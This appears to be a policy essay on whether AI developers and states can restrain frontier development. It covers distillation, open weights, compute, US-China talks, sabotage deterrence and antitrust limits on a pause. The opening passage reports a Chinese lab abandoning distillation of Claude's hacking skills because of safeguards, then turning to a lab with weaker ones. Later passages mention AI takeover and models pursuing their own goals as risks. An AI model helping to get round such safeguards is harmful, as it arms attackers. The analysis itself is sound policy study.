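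Zhipu's experience is closer to a test of whether copying helps followers keep up. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5, but gave up after finding that Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Barry estimates that GLM 5.3 lags the closed frontier by 6 to 7 months in hacking, compared with the usual 3 or 4 months on general tests. We would expect this difference if copying had been keeping the general gap short. But the leaders may have improved faster at hacking than at other things, and Zhipu did not stop copying altogether, since it turned to the top model of a second American lab, whose safeguards its staff judged to be weaker.

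That switch shows one way that having more leaders helps followers. A follower needs only one good teacher, so a single leader with poor defences can undo the efforts of the rest. If each leader has an 80% chance of blocking a campaign and their defences fail independently, the follower succeeds 20% of the time with one leader, 49% with three and 67% with five. Leaders can lower these odds by sharing what they learn about attackers, as the agencies recommend and Anthropic says it already does. Tom Uren is pessimistic about the whole effort (*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026).

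Amazon's Ergo is another rough comparison. Amazon has far more computing power than Moonshot, and nobody has accused it of secretly copying Claude, yet Ergo is three months further behind than Moonshot's model. Copying might explain the difference, but Amazon may also have been aiming for a cheap model instead of the best one.

This evidence suggests that followers would move noticeably slower on their own, but it can't distinguish a pace of 0.3 from one of 0.7. If the leader paused with a 6-month lead, followers would take 20 months to catch up at a pace of 0.3 and less than 9 at 0.7. The pace could also change during a pause, for instance if a government gave the followers more chips.

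Followers therefore limit how long leaders can hold back together, but they do not make restraint impossible. Followers would not catch up during a six-week pause under nearly any of these assumptions. A two-year pause would require a longer lead than any estimate for open-weight models, unless the followers were very slow or joined the pause.

### Switching off a model when others are free to download

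Released weights create a different problem, which arises even if followers make no further progress. A developer can stop offering a closed model within minutes, but it cannot recall downloaded copies of an open one, and anyone who has a copy can remove its safeguards. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a firm that releases early can still withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe. A developer that releases weights gives up that option, so it has more reason to test before release.

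Running the largest open models takes a lot of hardware. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up a terabyte, which is more than twelve H100 chips can hold in memory. Most users therefore rent access from hosting companies, and a government could order those companies to stop. But thirteen chips would be enough to hold the model, and under the strictest proposal for an international agreement, monitoring would start at 16. Someone with a single rack of servers could therefore keep running the model without being noticed.

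Open models also give customers an alternative when a developer withdraws a closed one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. It also reports that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion *tokens*, or pieces of text, a day. That was twice what OpenAI had handled for outside developers in late March, though the two figures come from different months and OpenAI's excludes ChatGPT.

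Mozilla finds that open and closed models are both good enough for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. It also reports that one open model scores two points below Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' index, at 30% of the price.

Large American companies have already moved some of their work to Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a report on the subject that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough. The chairs see a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. If they are right about the delay, customers who leave a developer during a shutdown may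 be slow to come back, so even a short shutdown could reduce the developer's market share for a long time.

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). A customer who lost access to Opus 5.5 could still complete about three quarters as many tasks by switching to Ergo, if their work resembled the test.

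Good substitutes have mixed effects on restraint. A developer that switches off its model loses more business when customers can move to another one the same day. But the shutdown is also less disruptive for everyone else. A hospital or bank that can switch models has less reason to demand that a dangerous one stay on, which could make it easier for a regulator to act.

How much danger a shutdown removes depends on the kind of danger. If the worry is criminal misuse, switching a model off removes only the abilities that downloadable models lack, currently roughly the last three to seven months of progress. Open copies of other models matter much less if the worry is that a particular model is pursuing its own goals. The developer of a closed model has the only copies, unless someone has stolen it, and can still stop it.

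### The argument that openness slows the race

Economists and philosophers have disagreed about whether openness makes AI races worse. Nick Bostrom analysed the question early on in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), written when leading labs still published much of their research. He considered openness about code, science, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals separately. In the short term, he expected openness to do mostly good. In the longer term, he thought that sharing safety methods and goals would probably still help, but that sharing code and science could leave competitors closer together when advanced AI arrived. A developer with a small lead has little time for precautions, so the winner might be one that had skipped them. He also thought openness had the benefit of making it harder for one group to monopolise the technology.

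Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about an ideal form of openness, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs then work from one shared frontier. Its speed depends on z, the average share of computing power that they spend on capability research. They all finish at the same time, so each of the N labs has a 1/N chance of the prize however much research it does. A lab's payoff is

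e^(−H(z)) × e^(−rT(z)) × (prize / N + other value)

where H(z) is the cumulative hazard, T(z) is the length of the race in months and r is the monthly discount rate. When one lab does a little more research, z rises by only 1/N as much. Both the added hazard and the time saved are therefore 1/N of what they would be if every lab did the same. The lab stops adding research when these balance:

added hazard / N = r × months saved / N

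The N on each side cancels, leaving the same condition as under a common rule, which is that a month's delay is worth accepting if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least r. The number of labs therefore doesn't affect the pace they choose. In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%, as it does under the common rule, but without anyone having to enforce a speed limit.

Openness slows the labs more than awarding the prize by lottery would. Both remove the reward for getting ahead, but under openness a lab that speeds itself up also speeds up every other lab, so it has to take into account the danger from all of them.

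Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal. First, labs publish after a delay, which gives the publisher a head start. By his formula, a six-month head start improves a lab's odds against each rival by 57%. Second, labs keep some research private, which restores a reason to speed up. Third, published findings reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out and which could use everyone else's findings without publishing their own.

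Private research looks like the most serious of the three. Suppose three labs share everything and are on course to finish in 69 months. If one of them secretly goes at full speed and finishes in 18 months, its chance of winning rises from 33% to 96% under Gan's formula. An agreement to share everything is therefore as tempting to break as an agreement to pause. It may also be harder to verify, because inspectors can look for chips that are training a model, but unpublished ideas leave no similar evidence.

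Bostrom and Gan differ mainly over this last private step. If a lab can add something of its own to what others have published, openness narrows the gap between competitors but leaves a prize for finishing first, which disappears if nothing stays private. The industry in 2026 is much closer to the first case, because the leading developers keep their best models closed and most open releases come from companies behind them. Even those releases are incomplete. Mozilla examined sixteen notable ones and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

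A weaker version of Gan's argument may still apply. Cheap open models limit what the leaders can charge, and Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that these models will destroy the leaders' profit margins. A smaller prize gives labs less reason to race. In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of the industry's value slows three labs about as much as halving the reward for speed. But open competition could also make speed more important. If followers can match any model within three or four months, a leader earns high margins only on its newest work and has to keep producing more. Doubling the reward for speed would cancel the effect of halving the prize's share. Evidence on how much a leader's prices fall when an open model catches up would help show which effect is stronger.

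## National AI projects and the number of states that matter

A developer that loses its customers to cheaper or newer models can go out of business. A state that falls behind in AI keeps its territory and tax revenue, so competition among states can't eliminate those that hold back. But it can still end their restraint, because a government that feels threatened may abandon its caution or lose power to politicians who never shared it.

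### What states fear, and what they can order

Governments worry less about lost revenue than about military inferiority. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that a nation three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. If he is right, a delay of a few weeks might make no difference to a state's security, while a delay of three years could leave it defenceless. States would then tolerate short pauses better than companies do, but fear long ones more. If AI research sped up, a delay much shorter than three years could be just as dangerous.

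States can change the number of actors, which companies can do only by buying each other. A government can order every developer on its territory to stop, so pausing five companies takes one decision instead of an agreement among all five. If each of five developers has a 90% chance of joining a pause and they decide independently, there is a 59% chance that all five join. If one government has a 90% chance of ordering them to pause, there is a 90% chance that all five stop.

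A government can also use the same power to prevent restraint, by forbidding a joint pause or refusing to let a company withdraw a model that the country's armed forces rely on. A company with military customers could therefore find it harder to switch off a running system than to pause its research.

### How many states could train a frontier model

Computing power gives a rough upper limit on the number of capable states. The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of where the world's AI computing power has gone since 2022, alongside data on all types of data centres from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

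| Place | Share of AI computing power | Data-centre capacity, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 56 gigawatts |
| China | about 10% | over 24 gigawatts |
| Everywhere else | about 18% | about 31 gigawatts |

Measured by AI computing power, the effective number of states is between 1.8 and 1.9, depending on how the 18% held outside the United States and China is divided among other countries. China has over 40% as much data-centre capacity as the United States but only a seventh as much AI computing power, because it is short of chips rather than buildings or electricity.

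Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows the size of China's compute shortage. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) identified the site's cooling equipment from satellite images, then used it to estimate the buildings' power capacity and number of chips. They estimated that the working buildings held the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. After a broad search, they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

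Even with 7% of the largest site's computing power, Horinger could complete a training run as large as Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5 in about 24 days, if its chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed. A single Chinese site could therefore train a model on the scale of the American frontier of August 2025. Colossus 2 could complete the same run in under two days.

The Chinese government could also pool chips that companies now hold separately. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, each with roughly three quarters of the performance of an H100. Together they would equal about 690,000 H100s, slightly more than SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five large American developers, was using in December 2025. China also has Nvidia chips. A pooled Chinese project would be a frontier actor, though with much less computing power than the leading American companies.

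The best estimate is that two states could stay near the frontier. About 21,000 H100s running for three months could supply the computing power estimated for GPT-5, and many rich countries could afford that many chips. But training a model as good as the best of 2025 would not put a country near the frontier of late 2026, when each leading company has more than a million H100 equivalents. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, in addition to the final training run. A joint European project is perhaps the most likely way to add a third state. There is little evidence on other governments' plans, so the estimate of two could be too low.

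Counting every national AI project would give a much higher number, because the label covers very different kinds of work. Switzerland's public universities trained their Apertus model from scratch in 2025, using roughly a tenth of the computing power estimated for GPT-5. That year, a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, which it built on a model from China's Alibaba. The Swiss can train a new model without anyone's help if they have the chips. A project that adapts foreign models depends on others to keep releasing better ones, so it is a follower, like a company that relies on distillation. Neither kind of project could prevent the United States and China from pausing together, though either could keep improving its own models during the pause.

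### Dependence on a few chip makers

No state can build a frontier AI system entirely from its own supplies. American companies design most of the chips, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. The United States and a few of its partners can therefore limit how fast almost any other state's project grows.

China is trying to escape this dependence, but its chip industry is far behind. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips each company makes by their performance, and estimates that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* implies an even wider gap, since it says that Huawei would still produce less than half of Nvidia's output if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. The two estimates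 are hard to reconcile, but both imply that China has a serious shortage.

The main current bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it running. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, it would have about as much as Nvidia. It would still produce only about 11% as much computing power, because Nvidia's chips would do nine times as much computing per gigabyte.

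Other countries can't easily turn to China instead. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips around the world because Chinese customers want more than it can make. If we treat Nvidia and Huawei as the only independent sources of chips, the effective number of sources is 1.08.

Dependence on chip makers lowers the effective number of states much more in a long race than during a pause, because chips that a state already owns keep working after its supplier cuts it off. If its rivals' computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for AI labs, a state that received no new chips would have a quarter of its former computing power relative to theirs after a year and a sixteenth after two. But if its rivals had paused and stopped adding chips, a state that refused to pause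 would keep the same relative computing power, and could use its old chips to gain on them even if its supplier sold it no new ones.

American export policy also partly determines whether China remains a small frontier actor or becomes a large one. CFR calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 at the earliest. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would provide about half the computing power that the five large American developers were using at the end of 2025.

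In November, Washington and the American labs tried to block smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and distillation all at once, as Parekh (2026) describes in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*. He expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine months. If so, the American companies could pause together for longer before a Chinese developer caught up.

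### The argument that rivalry with China rules out restraint

Many American politicians and executives think competition with China would defeat any agreement among companies. They expect the first country with sufficiently powerful AI to gain a decisive military advantage. They also think that if American companies stopped, Chinese ones would continue and no one could force them to stop, so Washington should neither encourage nor permit a pause. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI before anyone else.

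Amodei accepts part of this argument. In his November essay, the first reason he gives for opposing a pause is the need to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI. He also proposes that democracies form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to rivals. Such a coalition could reduce ten states to one negotiating party, but it would also give China more reason to fear what its members were building.

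The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, so competition with China is a weak objection to an American pause of a few weeks, but a strong one to a pause of a year or more that China does not join. It is also a weak objection to a joint pause, unless one thinks China would refuse or cheat.

### Why winning the race might not make a state safer

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual premises for racing to build superintelligence count against racing. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They then identify three dangers that a state would have to overcome to win.

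The first is war. If a state believes a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it, it has a reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories first. It might hold off if it did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought it could still win the race. But the premises assume that it understands the stakes, and a project this large would be hard to hide. The remaining reason to hold off is a close race, in which neither side can count on winning. A commanding American lead, which supporters of racing hope for, would therefore give China a reason to attack.

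The next danger is losing control of the AI. A state would need a sudden jump in capability to gain a decisive advantage, because rivals could match gradual progress or interfere with it. But developers would find a system hardest to control during a sudden jump, and a system able to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its owner. Finally, a state that kept control would have given enormous power to whoever ran the project, which might end democracy at home. A state with an 80% chance of avoiding each danger would have only about a 50% chance of avoiding all three.

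Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI* but dispute some of the premises. They doubt that the first state to build AGI could dominate the others, and they list several routes to catastrophe, including preventive war, misuse, AI takeover, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Because these routes rest on different assumptions, rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. If five independent dangers each had a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 23%.

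Supporters of racing make a good point when they reply that safety research may depend on having advanced models to study, so slowing AI could slow safety research too. Amodei thinks this was true in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. But he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

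Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In their illustration, two states get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whether the other holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0).

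The danger of catastrophe changes the game if it is large enough. Suppose any race has a probability d of ending in a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone. Racing alone is then worth 4 × (1 − d), which is less than 3 when d is above 25%. Above that point, a state prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to do so too. Katzke and Futerman call this a *trust dilemma*. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if the probability that every rival does so is at least

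2 × (1 − d) / (1 + 2d)

The table shows how likely each rival must be to hold back, assuming that rivals decide independently and that one racing state is enough to start the race.

| Chance of catastrophe | One rival | Two rivals | Nine rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88% | 94% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 45% | 84% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intended their payoffs only to rank the outcomes, so the exact percentages mean little. If a catastrophe is worse than domination by a rival, restraint requires less trust. But at every level of danger, ten states need far more confidence in one another than two do. The calculation also shows that the disagreement about racing is over how great the danger is. With these payoffs, a government that puts the danger below 25% would race even if it trusted its rival completely.

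Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to provide the missing trust. They assume that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would be outside the ordinary economy. This seems wrong in late 2026, because the most advanced models are commercial products, trained in the same data centres that serve customers. Verification would therefore be harder than Katzke and Futerman expected.

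### Four levels of agreement between states

Amodei's September plan includes four kinds of agreement that democratic and authoritarian governments might reach. Huamani and Chan list them from the most feasible to the least. The table's first column follows their account, and the other columns are inferences about how each agreement would work.

| Agreement | What a state gains by refusing | With two states | With ten states |
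|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow, dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons | Little | Useful, but leaves other sources of misuse open | Better, because each member closes off another source |
| Tests for dangerous abilities before release | Somewhat earlier releases | Covers nearly all the strongest models | Workable with a shared standards body |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Possibly a lead that keeps growing | Workable if inspectors can see inside the labs | Adds little until other states approach the limit |
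| Full pacing or a pause | The lead, if the pause lasts long enough | Lasts until an outsider catches up | Could last longer, but one capable state can end it |

At one end of this list, a ban on narrow uses needs many members, since a criminal or a careless company could cause harm from almost anywhere, but it requires so little that many states might sign. At the other end, a pause needs only the few states that could overtake the leaders, but they would have to give up a great deal. Barrett's treaty model has the same trade-off between how many states join and how much they give up.

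Amodei is relatively hopeful about the speed limit on AI self-improvement. He argues that slowing self-improvement from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage, and he compares the limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The analogy is weaker for verification, because inspectors could count missile silos in satellite images, while a company can use its own model for research without anyone outside noticing.

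A limit on data centres would be cruder but easier to check. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China cap the gigawatts of new capacity they build, then invite other countries to join. Countries far behind could build more than before to serve their own people. As with nuclear inspections, countries would declare their sites and accept visits at short notice.

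China might reject an equal cap on electricity use because it gets less computing from the same electricity. The Chinese site at Horinger provides roughly 300 to 400 H100 equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,000 at a site full of H100s. A cap on computing capacity would avoid this problem, but inspectors can't measure that capacity from space.

Any strict international limit also carries political risks. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many versions would concentrate power by centralising AI development, and that restraint could unwisely cede ground to authoritarian states.

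### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain states without a treaty. They expect that any state trying to dominate the others through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, and they call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that expects its project to fail has less reason to begin it. Rivals could start by secretly corrupting a training run, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and bomb the site if nothing else worked.

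The proposal relies on the threat of attack, which Katzke and Futerman describe as a danger of racing. It could produce stability or war, depending on whether both sides know which actions would provoke an attack and whether an attack would stay limited. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think carefully designed deterrence might help, but they also list preventive war among the catastrophic risks.

Deterrence is simplest with two states. Each knows whom to watch, and if one races, only the other can stop it. With more states, each may leave the risky job to someone else. Suppose that stopping a project is worth twice as much to a rival as the expected cost of retaliation, and that one attack always succeeds. A single rival would always attack. If k rivals decide separately and behave alike, the chance that none of them attacks is

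(cost / benefit)^(k / (k − 1))

Game theorists call this the *volunteer's dilemma*. The chance that nobody acts rises from 25% with two potential attackers to 46% with nine, so a state facing nine could reasonably hope to race without being attacked.

A larger group of states also has more opportunities to attack by mistake. If each of two states has a 1% chance per year of wrongly attacking the other, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 2% a year. If ten states each had that chance of attacking each of the others, there would be 90 possible attacks and about a 60% chance of at least one a year. Few states have both a project worth attacking and the means to attack others, so today's situation is closer to the two-state case.

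Changes in the industry have made sabotage less attractive even between two states. Large data centres are easy to find, but they now also serve ordinary customers, so attacking one would disrupt much more than research. Sabotage could delay the next model for months, but it could not erase what researchers had learned. It also might not shut down an existing system, since copies could be running elsewhere.

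### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of wider trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold further talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House promised another meeting by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans write "super intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI".

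EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the talks would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment. That agenda matches the second of Amodei's four levels. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning. The channel would help only with incidents that a government chose to report, so it would not reveal whether a rival was secretly training a model.

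Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That rule covers only one dangerous use, at the easiest of the four levels. No limit on the speed of development is publicly known, and it is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place.

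The United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the summit, and Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two countries had not settled their disputes over chips and export controls. American officials may see the restrictions as a way to preserve a lead that lets the United States slow down without falling behind. China could just as easily see them as evidence that the United States intends to win the race, which would make China less willing to hold back.

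The governments also disagree about how many states should take part. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety in Shenzhen, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing to talk to Washington directly but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). An agreement between the two states would be enough to slow frontier development for now, since hardly anyone else could continue it alone, but bans on misuse need the wider membership that China says it wants.

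## Antitrust law, new entrants and the case against concentration

Governments can agree to slow AI development without breaking antitrust law, but companies may not be able to. The law exists largely to stop rival firms from agreeing to compete less, and a joint pause is such an agreement. Under guidelines issued in 2000 and withdrawn in 2024, US agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together held at most 20% of a market, but this allowance did not cover plain agreements to cut output. Even if it had, it would have been little help, because a pause among developers with only 20% of the market would hardly slow frontier development.

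### How a US court would judge a pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. If a court put an agreement to pause AI development in that category, the companies would lose without being able to argue that the pause improved safety.

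Much of the antitrust risk depends on how the companies design the pause. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme that begins with tests for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. They all resume once the danger has been analysed and the models meet set safety thresholds. The table lists four ways to run the scheme and the legal risks of each, based on Felstead's analysis.

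| Version | Why developers pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because each developer decides for itself |
| Formal agreement | They have promised each other | High, because a court may find it illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each has a contract with the same auditor | Lower, but one developer's failed test still cuts its rivals' output |
| Legal requirement | A statute orders them to | Little, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

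The voluntary version is legally safe, but any developer that stops alone still faces the penalty for doing so. A formal agreement works better if it includes firm commitments, inspections and consequences for cheating, but Felstead points out that these features also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Any measure that detects cheating sooner also creates evidence of the agreement.

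Alaga and Schuett's scheme covers more than training. Developers would also hold back the failed model, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. Restricting access could amount to switching off a running system. It may also carry the greatest legal risk, because customers would lose a product they were already paying for, whereas the value of an untrained model is unknown. Developers cannot restrict access to models with open weights, so Alaga and Schuett want participants not to release the weights of frontier models.

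Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any deal. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and the risk of paying successful plaintiffs three times their losses.

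Under US antitrust law, a court can order any one member of an illegal agreement to pay triple the harm the whole group caused, and that member can't recover a share from the others. Suppose a pause by five developers cost their customers $1 billion in total. Each developer could owe $3 billion, including the smallest one, whose own customers might have suffered only a tenth of the harm. Adding members therefore increases what each could owe, because the new members' customers add their losses to the total.

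Antitrust law leaves companies free to copy each other. If one developer pauses publicly and its rivals separately decide to follow, they have made no agreement. In the market experiments, pairs could hold back to some extent without talking, while groups of four or more usually needed to talk. Antitrust law is therefore a bigger obstacle for a group the size of today's frontier than for two developers. Even a developer that pauses alone must be careful what it says, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that invites its rivals to collude, even if they decline.

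### The class action of 18 September

Six days after Amodei published his plan for slowing down, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. Their only claim, according to Levine (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, is that the four companies broke Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their models more slowly. The plaintiffs seek triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement.

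Subscription prices did not rise, but the plaintiffs argue that a subscription includes ongoing improvements, so customers who pay the same price for slower improvement are overpaying. They concede that the slowdown has not yet affected any product, because models take months to develop.

According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and contains no internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies from the other three companies' leaders as acceptance. They use Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence that they went ahead anyway. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google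 DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Of Alaga and Schuett's four versions, they accept the voluntary pause and the legal requirement but object to private agreements.

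The public statements look like thin evidence of a deal, since none of them named a speed or a date. The work Lehane mentioned could matter more if the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal records. But even a weak suit can discourage executives from saying publicly what they would do if their rivals slowed down, and such statements are one of the few ways developers can learn each other's intentions.

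By 3 October all four companies had received the complaint and none had responded. Their responses were due in mid-October, and the court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though he didn't think it had to take part in those conversations. Altman saw no need to wait for a waiver. Both may be right, because they were describing different activities. A developer can publish its test results under existing law, but a shared limit on the speed of development looks much more like a restriction of output.

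Some senators had wanted to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, ruled out any exemption for such powerful companies because they could use it to collude and stifle competition.

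Opposition extended beyond Republicans and officials. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks without one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed clearer guidance from regulators. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

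That guidance may be coming, as the Justice Department and the FTC are updating their rules on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Guidance would help companies share test results or warn each other about a dangerous flaw. It would give much less protection to a pause, because a regulator's promise not to sue doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the September suit is a private one.

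Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute that requires developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, though he doesn't expect one soon. The president already has a narrower option in the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives the members a legal defence against antitrust claims. An administration that describes the companies' request as an attempt to keep out competitors seems unlikely to use it.

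Sceptics reasonably worry that, under an open-ended antitrust waiver, companies could agree to slow down, save money on research while charging customers the same price, and describe this as a safety measure. A waiver would be harder to abuse if it applied only after a model failed a published test, expired automatically and required a government official to attend the talks. Those conditions would also make it less useful against dangers that no test yet detects.

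### How a pause attracts newcomers

Legal protection would not stop new companies from entering the field. High prices attract newcomers to a cartel's market, and Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 survey of cartels lists entry among their biggest challenges. A pause need not raise prices, but it gives newcomers time to catch up, and it may lead ambitious researchers to look for an employer that hasn't paused.

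Gan's contest formula gives a rough idea of how much a newcomer would gain from an agreement among the leaders that does not bind it. Suppose the newcomer would finish two years after three equal leaders if nobody paused. With Gan's main value for contest sensitivity, its chance of winning is as follows:

| Delay to all three leaders | Newcomer's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2% |
| 6 weeks | 5.8% |
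| 12 months | 12% |
| 24 months | 25% |

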